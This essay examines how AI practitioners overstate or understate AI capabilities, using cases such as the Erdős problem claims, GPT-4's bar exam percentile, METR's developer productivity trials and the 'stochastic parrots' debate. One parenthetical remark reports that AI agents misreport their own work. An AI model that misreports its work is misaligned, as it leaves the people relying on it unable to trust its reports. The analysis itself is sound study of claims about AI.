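# How overclaiming and underclaiming by AI practitioners shaped public and policy beliefs about AI

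## What counts as overclaiming or underclaiming?

Overclaiming about artificial intelligence (AI) means saying that AI systems are, or will be, more capable than the evidence supports. Underclaiming means saying that they are, or will be, less capable than the evidence supports. Practitioners, the people who build, research or sell AI systems in companies, universities and institutes, have done both for decades. Even the field's name was promotional, since John McCarthy coined it in 1955 to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, 2026). Journalists, voters and governments rely heavily on what practitioners tell them, because few outsiders can examine a new system closely and nobody can examine one that does not exist yet.

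"Overclaiming" is an old complaint in science. Samuel Bowman, a New York University researcher in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, named its counterpart in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). Bowman chose the word "for lack of a better term" to describe scholarly claims which imply that the best current systems are "significantly less capable than they actually are". Most of the paper's examples are old or misread test results. Bowman noted that researchers who overclaim generally overstate the worth of their own methods or ideas, whereas underclaiming often means playing down existing methods. Overclaimers have an obvious interest in being believed, and reviewers know to watch for it. An underclaim can be mistaken for modesty, and Bowman asked reviewers to hold it to the same standard of evidence.

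Bowman compared claims with what systems can actually do. For public debate a slightly different yardstick works better, namely what the evidence supported when the speaker spoke. Nobody has direct access to a system's true abilities, and a forecast concerns abilities that may not exist yet. The pair of words has also spread beyond scholarly papers. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), an essay on using AI in public deliberation, applies "overclaiming" to technology enthusiasts and to people who fear that AI will end humanity, on the ground that both exaggerate what the tools can do. (Engineers now use the word for AI agents that misreport their own work as well, as in *K-Bench* (2026), where judges tagged 31.4% of their assessments with it. That is a fault in machines, and a separate subject.)

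### Four kinds of claim

A practitioner can misstate what a system does now, what it will do by some date, what it can never do, or what dangers it poses. Each kind of claim needs different evidence.

Claims about the present are the easiest to check. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that the company's GPT-5 model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", hard questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Nusca reported in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). GPT-5 had found published solutions to problems that Bloom's site listed as "open" only because he had not seen a paper solving them. The post was soon removed.

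A dated forecast is different because it can't be tested when it is made. In 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, predicted that digital computers would match human abilities on four milestones within a decade, according to an essay in *Boston Review*. A reader in 1958 could assess only their reasons for the prediction, but by 1968 it was possible to check how many of the milestones computers had reached.

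Claims about what AI can never do are the hardest to support. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, "cannot, by themselves" plan. A plan here is a sequence of actions that turns a given starting state into a given goal, and software can check whether it works. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. Claude 3 Opus, a rival model, solved 356 of 600 block-stacking puzzles in ordinary wording but none once the experimenters disguised the names, which suggested that it was recalling plans more than making them. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, later wrote 360 new and much harder tasks. GPT-3.5 solved none of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, solved 245, against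 234 for the best conventional planning program, and still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names.

The measurements by Kambhampati and colleagues hold up, but they overclaimed when they went from saying that these models fail to plan to saying that such models cannot. Their theoretical reason was that a system that spends the same time on every next word, however hard the question, cannot be doing principled reasoning. They also remarked that training on step-by-step data changes the question, so a defender could say that the newer models, which write out long chains of intermediate work, are a different kind of system. That defence preserves the claim by limiting it to systems that few people now have in mind when they ask whether AI can plan.

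Claims about danger combine a statement about capability with a statement about harm. Bowman quotes one from 2015, in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about powerful AI to worrying about "overpopulation on mars". The comparison reassures only people who accept the forecast that such systems are very far off. Warnings also combine the two kinds of statement, but they predict harm instead of dismissing it. They are hard to judge afterwards, because people who heed a warning may prevent the harm it predicted.

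### When a false claim is not an overclaim

If an engineer gives a product a 70% chance of working by Christmas and it doesn't work, that failure alone does not make the estimate an overclaim. Calibration is the match between how confident a speaker is and how often the speaker is right, so about three in ten of the things a well-calibrated engineer calls 70% likely should fail to happen. If they all happened, the engineer would have been too cautious.

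One miss therefore shows very little. Ten forecasts show only somewhat more, because a speaker whose 70% means exactly 70% will still get five or fewer out of ten right about 15% of the time. With a hundred forecasts, that speaker would almost never get fifty or fewer right. These figures assume that the outcomes are independent, but most forecasts about AI are not, because one surprise about the pace of progress makes many of them fail together. Formal methods of scoring forecasts also require numbers, which practitioners often don't give. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, quotes Elon Musk's 2015 description of self-driving as "almost...a solved problem", from which we can't tell how likely he thought it was that the remaining part would take more than five years.

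A claim can be an overclaim when it is made even if it later comes true. Bowman's example of hype in the research literature was a 2018 paper by Hany Hassan and colleagues that claimed human parity in machine translation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* observes that the claim looked much more reasonable by 2025, but the evidence from 2018 had not become any stronger.

Mathematics has supplied several such cases. Less than three months after Weil's post, an AI system called Aristotle produced a formal proof of Erdős Problem 728. A search found no earlier solution, which according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) made it the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI had solved autonomously. This later success does not mean that Weil was merely early, because his claim was about ten particular problems that GPT-5 had not solved. Another Erdős problem that AI solved in January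 2026, number 397, turned out to be an exercise from a 2012 Chinese team selection test, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

Hindsight distorts sceptical claims too. In August 2026 *Scientific American* ran the headline "No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math". It was accurate, because Anthropic's model Claude had given up on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, and had instead raised the share of those zeros known to lie in the right place from 41.6% to 67.2%. A proof of the hypothesis, found with AI, arrived in November 2026, but that doesn't make the August headline any less accurate. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay published in August on the blog Schneier on Security, looks worse in hindsight. It rated AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic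 mathematicians". Whether that was an underclaim at the time depends on what the models could do in August and how much of it outsiders could see.

### Words that shift their meaning

We can judge whether a claim is overclaiming or underclaiming only if we know what it means. LaCroix and colleagues describe how AI terms carry two meanings, a narrow technical one for specialists and a rich everyday one for everybody else. A speaker can benefit from the everyday meaning and fall back on the technical one when challenged, a practice they call "glosslighting". One of their examples is "reasoning". The paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, left open in its text whether the model was actually reasoning, but its title was "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". LaCroix and colleagues require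 only that the effect be foreseeable, not that the speaker intend to deceive. This seems the right standard, since intent usually can't be observed.

"AGI", for artificial general intelligence, is a worse term because it has no agreed definition and promises about it concern an undefined future. It loosely means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that this keeps the promises alive by making them almost impossible to verify in the present. Long deadlines also make predictions hard to disprove. In 2000 the mathematician Timothy Gowers predicted that computers would revolutionise pure mathematics "during the next century". An article in The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, presents the forecast as now starting to come true. It may well have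 been a good forecast, but no event before about 2100 could have shown it to be false.

The word "AI" can itself make a claim vague. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of academic abstracts that evaluate language models. They estimated that 52.5% state their conclusions about AI in general, though each study had tested particular models, typically weaker than the best available at the time. They add that these conclusions aren't necessarily wrong, because a stronger model might have failed as well. The dispute over planning went better than most because "plan" was defined in a way that could be tested. If Kambhampati and colleagues had said instead that models lack "true understanding", Corrêa and colleagues would have had no way to test the claim.

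### Hype, and how much evidence is enough

Scholars use "hype" in several ways. Thais defines AI hype as any claim about performance or capability without empirical or rigorous theoretical support, which makes it nearly a synonym for overclaiming. Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon (2023), in *Technology hypes*, instead describe a rise and then a fall in the audience's attention and confidence. The consultancy Gartner draws this as a "hype cycle", a curve in which expectations peak, collapse and then settle, though Bareis and colleagues cite the criticism that it is a "folk theory" without empirical validation. In the most practical usage, which combines the two, hype means exaggerated expectations of a technology that spread with rising public attention, so it involves many people, whereas a single person can overclaim.

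The philosopher Kristen Intemann raises a difficulty for all these definitions. Virtually every scientific claim goes beyond the existing evidence, because science aims to generalise, so exaggeration is a fault only past some threshold. *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (Intemann, 2020) argues that the threshold depends on the audience and on the consequences of a mistake. Intemann defines hype as inappropriate exaggeration of benefits, and alarmism as inappropriate exaggeration of risks. Neither requires a false statement, because leaving out context can also mislead. Intemann's test case is Patricia Hunt, a biologist who found in 1998 that the chemical BPA, leaching from plastic cages, damaged the eggs of mice. Hunt warned the public while the evidence about humans was thin, partly because baby bottles contained BPA. Industry representatives called the warning alarmist.

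The same disagreement arises over warnings about AI, and part of it goes away when speakers separate how probable a disaster is from how much it matters. If the evidence supports a one in ten chance of disaster, a speaker can give that figure and call it far too high without overclaiming, but saying that the disaster will happen is an overclaim. The rest of the disagreement is about how much risk is tolerable and who should decide, which is Intemann's point about values.

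### From practitioner to policy

An overclaim does little harm if nobody hears it. The obvious route for claims runs from practitioners to the press, then to the public, and then to policymakers, though practitioners also speak to policymakers directly. Gringras and Salahshoor give a hypothetical example of an underclaim that spreads this way. A clinical study tests a cheap model with its reasoning mode off, and its abstract concludes that LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper prints "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads it lowers their opinion of AI, and the finding enters the documents that regulators cite. Every step is plausible, but each needs its own evidence.

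The most direct evidence that a claim passed from practitioner to press is a quotation that names the speaker. Researchers must read the whole article, though, because it may also include a rebuttal, as Nusca's report did when it printed Bloom's rebuttal alongside Weil's claim. A content analysis, in which researchers code many articles by fixed rules, shows whether such a case is typical. Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, coded three leading US dailies and found mostly cautious coverage, with a more positive tone only where developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Intemann objects that counting mentions of benefits against mentions of risks assumes the two deserve equal space and misses whatever an article leaves out. Analyzing articles also cannot establish how readers interpreted them.

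Researchers need surveys and experiments to tell whether a claim changed public beliefs. Repeated surveys show whether beliefs shift over time. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read a claim or not, so any later difference between the groups comes from the claim, apart from chance. This can show that a claim is able to change minds, but it may not show whether the change lasts beyond the questionnaire or happens among people who only half-notice a headline. The best evidence that a claim influenced policy is documentary, such as a statute, hearing transcript or national strategy that cites a practitioner's statement. Even that can mislead, because politicians also quote experts to support what they already meant to do.

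Practitioners' claims and public expectations could easily rise together without either causing the other, so the much simpler method of comparing them year by year would not show influence. A better product gives executives something to boast about and also impresses users. Influence can also run from the public to practitioners, when public excitement and investors' money reward the boldest promises. Thais asserts, without testing it, that development, media coverage, public perception and regulation influence one another in a cycle. Such a cycle would produce this correlation but leave open how much of it practitioners had caused. People who already like AI may also read more about it.

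False claims are the most useful for tracing where a belief came from. People who believe that chatbots write decent emails may have learned it from an advertisement or from trying one. But if someone believed in late 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, the belief almost certainly goes back to Weil's post, because there was no evidence for it.

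## Why do practitioners overstate what AI can do?

Weil's post about the Erdős problems was false, but that doesn't show that he knew it was. A speaker overclaims in bad faith only if they know that a claim goes beyond the evidence, or suspect it and avoid finding out. Many overclaims instead come from practitioners picking up misleading vocabulary, choosing flattering comparisons, posting before checking their claims, or misjudging their own tools. Money is behind some of these overclaims, and although it looks like the most damning motive, it also influences people who sincerely believe in what they are selling.

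### Money

Practitioners depend on people who can't easily check their claims. LaCroix and colleagues argue that impressive terms signal novelty to academic reviewers, set a product apart in a crowded market, and suggest to investors that a business can grow. The label "artificial intelligence" served similar purposes in 1955. It attracted funds for the Dartmouth workshop and distinguished McCarthy's project from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's programme for studying feedback and control.

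McCarthy's need for money gave him a reason to choose an ambitious name, but he seems to have believed in the ambition. The workshop proposal was based on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, and he spent his career trying to build such machines.

The evidence of bad faith is sometimes much stronger. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Saniger had raised more than $40 million by telling them that AI completed customers' purchases, when, according to the indictment, contractors in the Philippines did nearly all of that work by hand. A founder can look up how many orders the software handled, so a false figure would be hard to explain as optimism. Executives who promise AGI within a few years have no comparable figure to check, so if they turn out to be wrong, that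 is weaker evidence that they were lying.

Exaggeration can also benefit an individual researcher while harming the field. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, points out that a bubble brings publicity and abundant resources in the short term, then a sharp, unpredictable loss of resources when it collapses. Wilson concedes that one researcher's careful management of expectations is unlikely to change how the public sees the field. Restraint therefore puts careful researchers at a disadvantage now and does little to prevent a collapse that will hurt careful and careless researchers alike.

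### Names that promise too much

AI researchers can mislead themselves with the names they give parts of their programs. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called labels such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" "wishful mnemonics" because they describe what the researcher hopes the code will do. A researcher who then reports that the program understands is only repeating the label, and is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". McDermott suggested calling the routine something like "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still found the claim convincing.

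McDermott's essay also criticized researchers who build one version of a program, identify its shortcomings, and then write as though the improved version existed. This discourages others from doing the work, because it seems to be finished. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a blog post that borrows McDermott's title, Paine (2009) thought that this still happened 33 years later, and not only in AI.

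McDermott didn't think these people were frauds. He admitted to the same faults and described most AI workers as "responsible people who are aware of the pitfalls of a difficult field". He worried about the reputation of a field that, as he wrote at the start of the essay, had "always been on the border of respectability".

Names do more harm once they reach people outside the field. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell extended McDermott's complaint to benchmarks, the sets of tasks researchers use to compare systems. Researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test. After a program beat people on one reading comprehension test, a headline ran "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". Mitchell thought it unsurprising that readers drew this broader conclusion from the test's name.

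"Agent" is a more recent case. LaCroix and colleagues say that in technical use an agent can be any program that maps inputs to outputs, perhaps in a loop, whereas in everyday use an agent has intentions and can bear responsibility. Google describes its agents as showing "reasoning, planning, and memory" and some autonomy. Soon after it promoted them heavily in 2025, a headline read "Who's to Blame When AI Agents Screw Up?" The word allows the same glosslighting as "reasoning". It is an example of what LaCroix and colleagues call strategic polysemy, in which the speaker benefits from a word's several senses, as opposed to innocent ambiguity, which brings no such benefit.

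One reader might think they go too far, since they treat "agentic" AI largely as old software architecture under a new label.

By late 2025, developers were telling METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, that they often worked on something unrelated while an agent finished its task. A program that can carry out a task on its own has some claim to be called an agent in the everyday sense. Under McDermott's test, a name is no longer wishful once the program does what the name implies.

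An individual's use of a word like "learn" to describe AI seldom implies bad faith. Wilson notes that "learn" has been a technical term since Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper on a program that played checkers, and specialists now hardly notice its everyday meaning. Companies have less excuse, because researchers have complained about such words since 1976, and a marketing department that chooses one today can foresee how the public will take it.

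### A flattering comparison

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI launched GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the test most US states use to license lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. News outlets and legal scholars repeated the figure. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) investigated where it came from.

OpenAI's technical report gives no source for its claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, though it explains how the company worked out most of its other exam percentiles. The body that writes the bar exam publishes no percentiles. The claim may have come from a footnote in a draft paper by Katz and colleagues, who ran the simulated exam. They wrote that GPT-4 would come close to the 90th percentile, based on a chart from a recent sitting. Their own results were scores rather than percentiles,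 and Martínez implies that OpenAI may have inferred the "top 10%" itself, according to Fast Company Middle East.

Until 2019 Illinois published percentile charts for its own, similar bar exam. The chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 out of 400 at the 90th percentile, and GPT-4 scored 298. But most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score much lower. The median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's score is only at about the 68th percentile among July candidates.

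July candidates also include people who have failed before, so Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-time candidates, assuming their scores follow a bell curve. Finally, Martínez compared GPT-4 with only those who qualified as lawyers, using the part of that curve above the pass mark.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
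| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(Martínez's abstract gives 48th, not 45th, for the whole exam in the last row.) GPT-4's score is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the comparison group. Hardly anyone wanted to know how GPT-4 compares with a group made up mostly of people who had already failed the exam. Someone who wants to know how it compares with a new lawyer needs the last row.

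The score itself is also open to doubt. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result but questioned the essay marks, which make up half the total. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports that the graders were lawyers with no experience of marking this exam, and that they did not use its standard rubrics or its procedures for blinding and calibration. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the original researchers rejected Martínez's lower estimate, though nobody disputes that 298 is a passing score.

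OpenAI did not invent its bar exam percentile, which roughly matches a real chart, but there were warning signs. GPT-4 had gained about 80 percentile points over its predecessor on the bar exam, compared with 40 on the law school admission test, and had scored far below the 90th percentile on three other exams that involve writing. OpenAI still described its percentiles as "conservative" and used this one on its product page to show that GPT-4 outperformed ChatGPT. Either carelessness or cynicism could explain this. The missing source counts most against the company, because a citation would have let readers see the problem.

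### Haste

Weil's false claim about the Erdős problems was a rewording of a true one by Mark Sellke, an OpenAI researcher. Sellke had posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open", which Weil changed to "previously unsolved". Bloom's website did list the problems as open, but Weil's wording meant that no one had solved them. Sébastien Bubeck, a colleague who had also promoted the result, conceded that the model had only found solutions in the existing literature, and added that searching the literature is hard work. He was right about the difficulty, and a post presenting the result as a hard literature search would have been accurate.

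Haste explains this episode better than deceit, since someone trying to deceive would be unlikely to choose a claim that the keeper of the list could refute as soon as he read it. But haste does not fully excuse a vice president with a large audience, particularly when the mistake makes the company look better than it is and one message to Bloom would have prevented it.

AI did solve an open Erdős problem, number 728, less than three months after Weil's post. The proof was formal, so software can check each step. This check protects against a wrong proof but doesn't show that the result is new. Somebody still has to search for earlier solutions. The people behind the Problem 728 result did that search, which Weil had skipped.

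### Sincere error

People can misjudge AI even after using it for weeks, with nothing to sell and no time pressure. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

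METR compared the average time programmers took on tasks when AI was allowed with the average time they took without it. The programmers forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. METR found that allowing AI increased the time by 19%.

These programmers used AI but did not build it, so they don't count as practitioners here. However, METR also gave machine-learning experts, some from leading AI companies, a detailed description of the study and asked them to predict the result. They predicted that AI would cut the time by 38%, and economists predicted 39%.

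The slowdown is less certain than the finding that programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed. The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, the programmers reported their own working times, and they knew their projects unusually well, which leaves AI less room to help. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five of them contributed. They warned that the result did not show that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would fail to help in the same setting. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust summary than "AI slows down developers".

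METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. This time, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger because some programmers refused to take part, not wanting to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it.

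Later work has avoided that problem by giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, randomly assigned participants to use Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models, and gave them all eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. This shows how much one model improves on another, but not how much time either saves over working without AI.

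METR spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. Commercial interests also affected what METR could publish, since Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't fully check them.

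The belief that AI speeds up technical work is much better founded than it was in early 2025, but people's estimates of the size of the effect remain doubtful. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording. Seven people gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR leans towards thinking this is because they knew about the earlier trial.

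## Why do some researchers understate what AI can do?

While AI companies made many flattering comparisons, Bowman found that academic papers about language technology often understated what it could do. The experiments behind these errors were usually sound, but later researchers cited them as evidence for something they didn't show.

### Old failures cited as current

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested programs on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages. They wrote a simple algorithm that added distracting text to the passages, which fooled many of the best programs but not people. The result rightly lowered expectations. Bowman compared the best program from that experiment with two later ones using F1 scores, which measure out of 100 how closely a system's answers match the correct ones.

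| System | Year | Original test | Altered test, version 1 | Altered test, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Within two years, researchers had halved the error on the altered tests. Yet in 2020 an award-winning paper by Tal Linzen cited Jia and Liang as evidence of how "current deep learning systems" behave on unfamiliar text. Several other widely cited papers did much the same. Linzen's citation was defensible, because XLNet still lost 20 points on the first altered test and people did not have this problem. But a reader who followed the citation would have found a figure from a previous generation of systems.

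Researchers can understate what AI can do because analyses of models often appear long after the models are released. Bowman took ten random papers on the inner workings of language models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, which Google had released in 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the paper analysing it was nearly three years. At another conference later in 2021, it was two years. Anyone who reviews these papers will compare the successes of today's systems with the failures of older ones, and may conclude that the successes aren't real. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while DeBERTa, a newer model that runs with almost the same code, scored 96%.

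Careful analysis takes time, and researchers have good reason to keep using a model whose behaviour others have already documented. Ten papers are also a small sample, but Gringras and Salahshoor's much larger audit found the same habit in the chatbot era.

### From meaning to performance

In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller argued that training a system only to predict text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". They defined meaning as the relation between language and something outside language. They reasoned that a system trained only on text has no access to anything outside language, so it can't learn that relation.

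Bowman accepted this argument under that definition of meaning, but pointed out that it predicts little. A translation program could build a detailed model of the world from text alone and use it for every sentence, and by Bender and Koller's definition it would still translate without meaning, however good the translations were. The argument also doesn't cover models that learn from images or human labels as well as text.

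Other researchers cited Bender and Koller's paper as though it were about how well language models perform. Utama and colleagues used it to support the claim that successful language models are "simply better in leveraging biased patterns". Jang and Lukasiewicz cited it to motivate a new training technique, but that technique still used only text and so could not have helped if Bender and Koller were right. The effect resembles glosslighting, even if nobody intended it, because readers took the critics' respectable argument about a technical sense of "meaning" as a claim about the everyday sense.

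### Tests that models must fail

Researchers sometimes build a test by asking people to write questions while a model answers them, and keeping the questions it gets wrong. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the score is almost useless as a measure of how capable the model is, because any model that ever makes a mistake will get zero on a collection of its own mistakes. Similar models will also do badly. Bowman noted that the same could be done to a person. Careful people disagree with the majority on some questions of interpretation, so a careful person would score 0% on a test made up of those questions.

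Talmor and colleagues used test results to claim that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". The results supported only the weaker claim that people had found sentences with negation on which particular models failed.

### Why researchers do it, and what it costs

Bowman thought that well-meaning researchers understated what AI can do because they had seen exaggerated claims collapse and went too far in resisting hype. One early reader of the paper agreed that the mistakes were real but doubted this explanation, because academics play down existing work even in fields that have no hype to resist. A new method looks better beside a weak old one, a paper needs an unsolved problem, and authors copy citations from each other without rereading the original. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, cited Jia and Liang's result to describe a weakness that their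 own method was supposed to fix, which doesn't look like an attempt to resist hype.

Delphi's developers reported that their model, which makes ethical judgements, was right 91% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-3 was right 52% of the time, about as accurate as a coin flip. With better instructions and a few examples, GPT-3 reached about 84%, so most of the apparent gap came from how the developers had prompted GPT-3. Understating an existing model's ability in this way also exaggerates what the new method adds.

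Bowman largely conceded the point, and explained that a charitable account of people's motives was less likely to lose the readers whom the paper criticised. Bowman also replied that many researchers in the field now analyse models instead of building them, so they have no method of their own to sell. For the papers that Bowman listed, I'd say the ordinary explanation

 fits better.

The harm done by understating what AI can do matters more than the motive. Bowman argued that researchers who exaggerate a system's weaknesses lose the trust of the people they most need to persuade. For example, a researcher who wants a company to stop screening job applications with a biased language model might tell its managers that the model doesn't understand language. The managers can see that the model does what they bought it for, because the bias harms applicants and not them. They then have little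 reason to believe the researcher's next claim, which is true, that the model is biased.

Bowman also worried that if researchers understate what systems can do, governments will have less warning of changes to work, surveillance and propaganda. Researchers who think fears of catastrophe are mistaken also need to describe current systems accurately, or nobody will believe their reassurances. Both arguments are plausible, but Bowman gave no example of a company that had ignored a critic for understating what AI can do. Bowman proposed a modest rule that anyone reporting a failure should make clear what kind of model failed.

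### "Stochastic parrots"

The best-known dismissal of language models comes from a 2021 paper on their harms by Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. They described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data "without any reference to meaning", and called it a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Bender coined the phrase, as Garson confirmed with her and reported in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

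The phrase "stochastic parrot" spread much further than the paper's arguments about harm. Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* reports that the American Dialect Society added a special AI category to its 2023 word-of-the-year contest, and "stochastic parrot" won that category. Ben Zimmer, who chaired the society's new words committee, wrote a column about the phrase in the Wall Street Journal. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, lists a talk by the actor Stephen Fry, a New York Magazine profile of Bender, a hoodie and some stickers as examples of its spread. *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) is an interview about the metaphor's influence on public debate and teaching.

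Whether the phrase is an underclaim depends on how people read it. As a statement about meaning, it follows from Bender and Koller's argument, and no test score can refute it. An AI system's proof of Erdős Problem 728 doesn't refute it either, because a proof checker also manipulates symbols without reference to the outside world, and people still trust its results. This is the best defence of the phrase, along with the fact that it was mainly meant to warn readers not to mistake fluent text for the words of someone who means them.

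But a parrot repeats what it has heard, and most people who hear the phrase will expect a machine that can't produce anything new. That expectation was about performance, and the proof of Problem 728 refutes it. Careless readers are not the only ones to blame. Bowman points out that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that "no actual language understanding is taking place" partly from scores on data that researchers had filtered to remove questions weak models could answer, and such filtering can distort scores by any amount.

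### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 critics began applying the phrase to reasoning models, a newer kind of system that writes out long chains of intermediate work before it answers. They cited *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested such models on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is there too.

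The experimenters gave each model 25 attempts at each size, and software checked every move. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point they wrote less, though they had room to write more. Giving them the algorithm to carry out made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

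The Guardian and the Wall Street Journal covered Apple's paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*. In *AI flunks logic test*, an article for the site TechSpot, Jeffrey described the failures as "proving they're not reasoning so much as rehashing patterns". An essay in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, raised the possibility of "a knockout blow for LLMs" in its title and treated the results as support for Kambhampati's earlier criticism. The coverage dropped the "may" from Apple's conclusion, though the paper's own title did little to encourage caution.

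#### The objections

Within days, Lawsen (2025) responded with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. It pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, yet Apple had marked models as failing when they didn't solve those versions.

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflected limits on output length. Each move takes about ten tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens can list the moves for 12 or 13 disks at most. Lawsen admitted that this doesn't explain failures at 8 disks, and suggested instead that models had cut their answers short. One had stopped "to avoid making this too long". Several models nearly always succeeded when asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, although Lawsen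 ran too few trials for firm statistics.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. With 8 disks, models typically made their first illegal or wrong move around move 40 of 255, long before they reached their output limit. They also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues rejected the request to let models answer with a program, arguing that such programs are probably in the training data. A teacher who sets an integration problem, they wrote, already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands.

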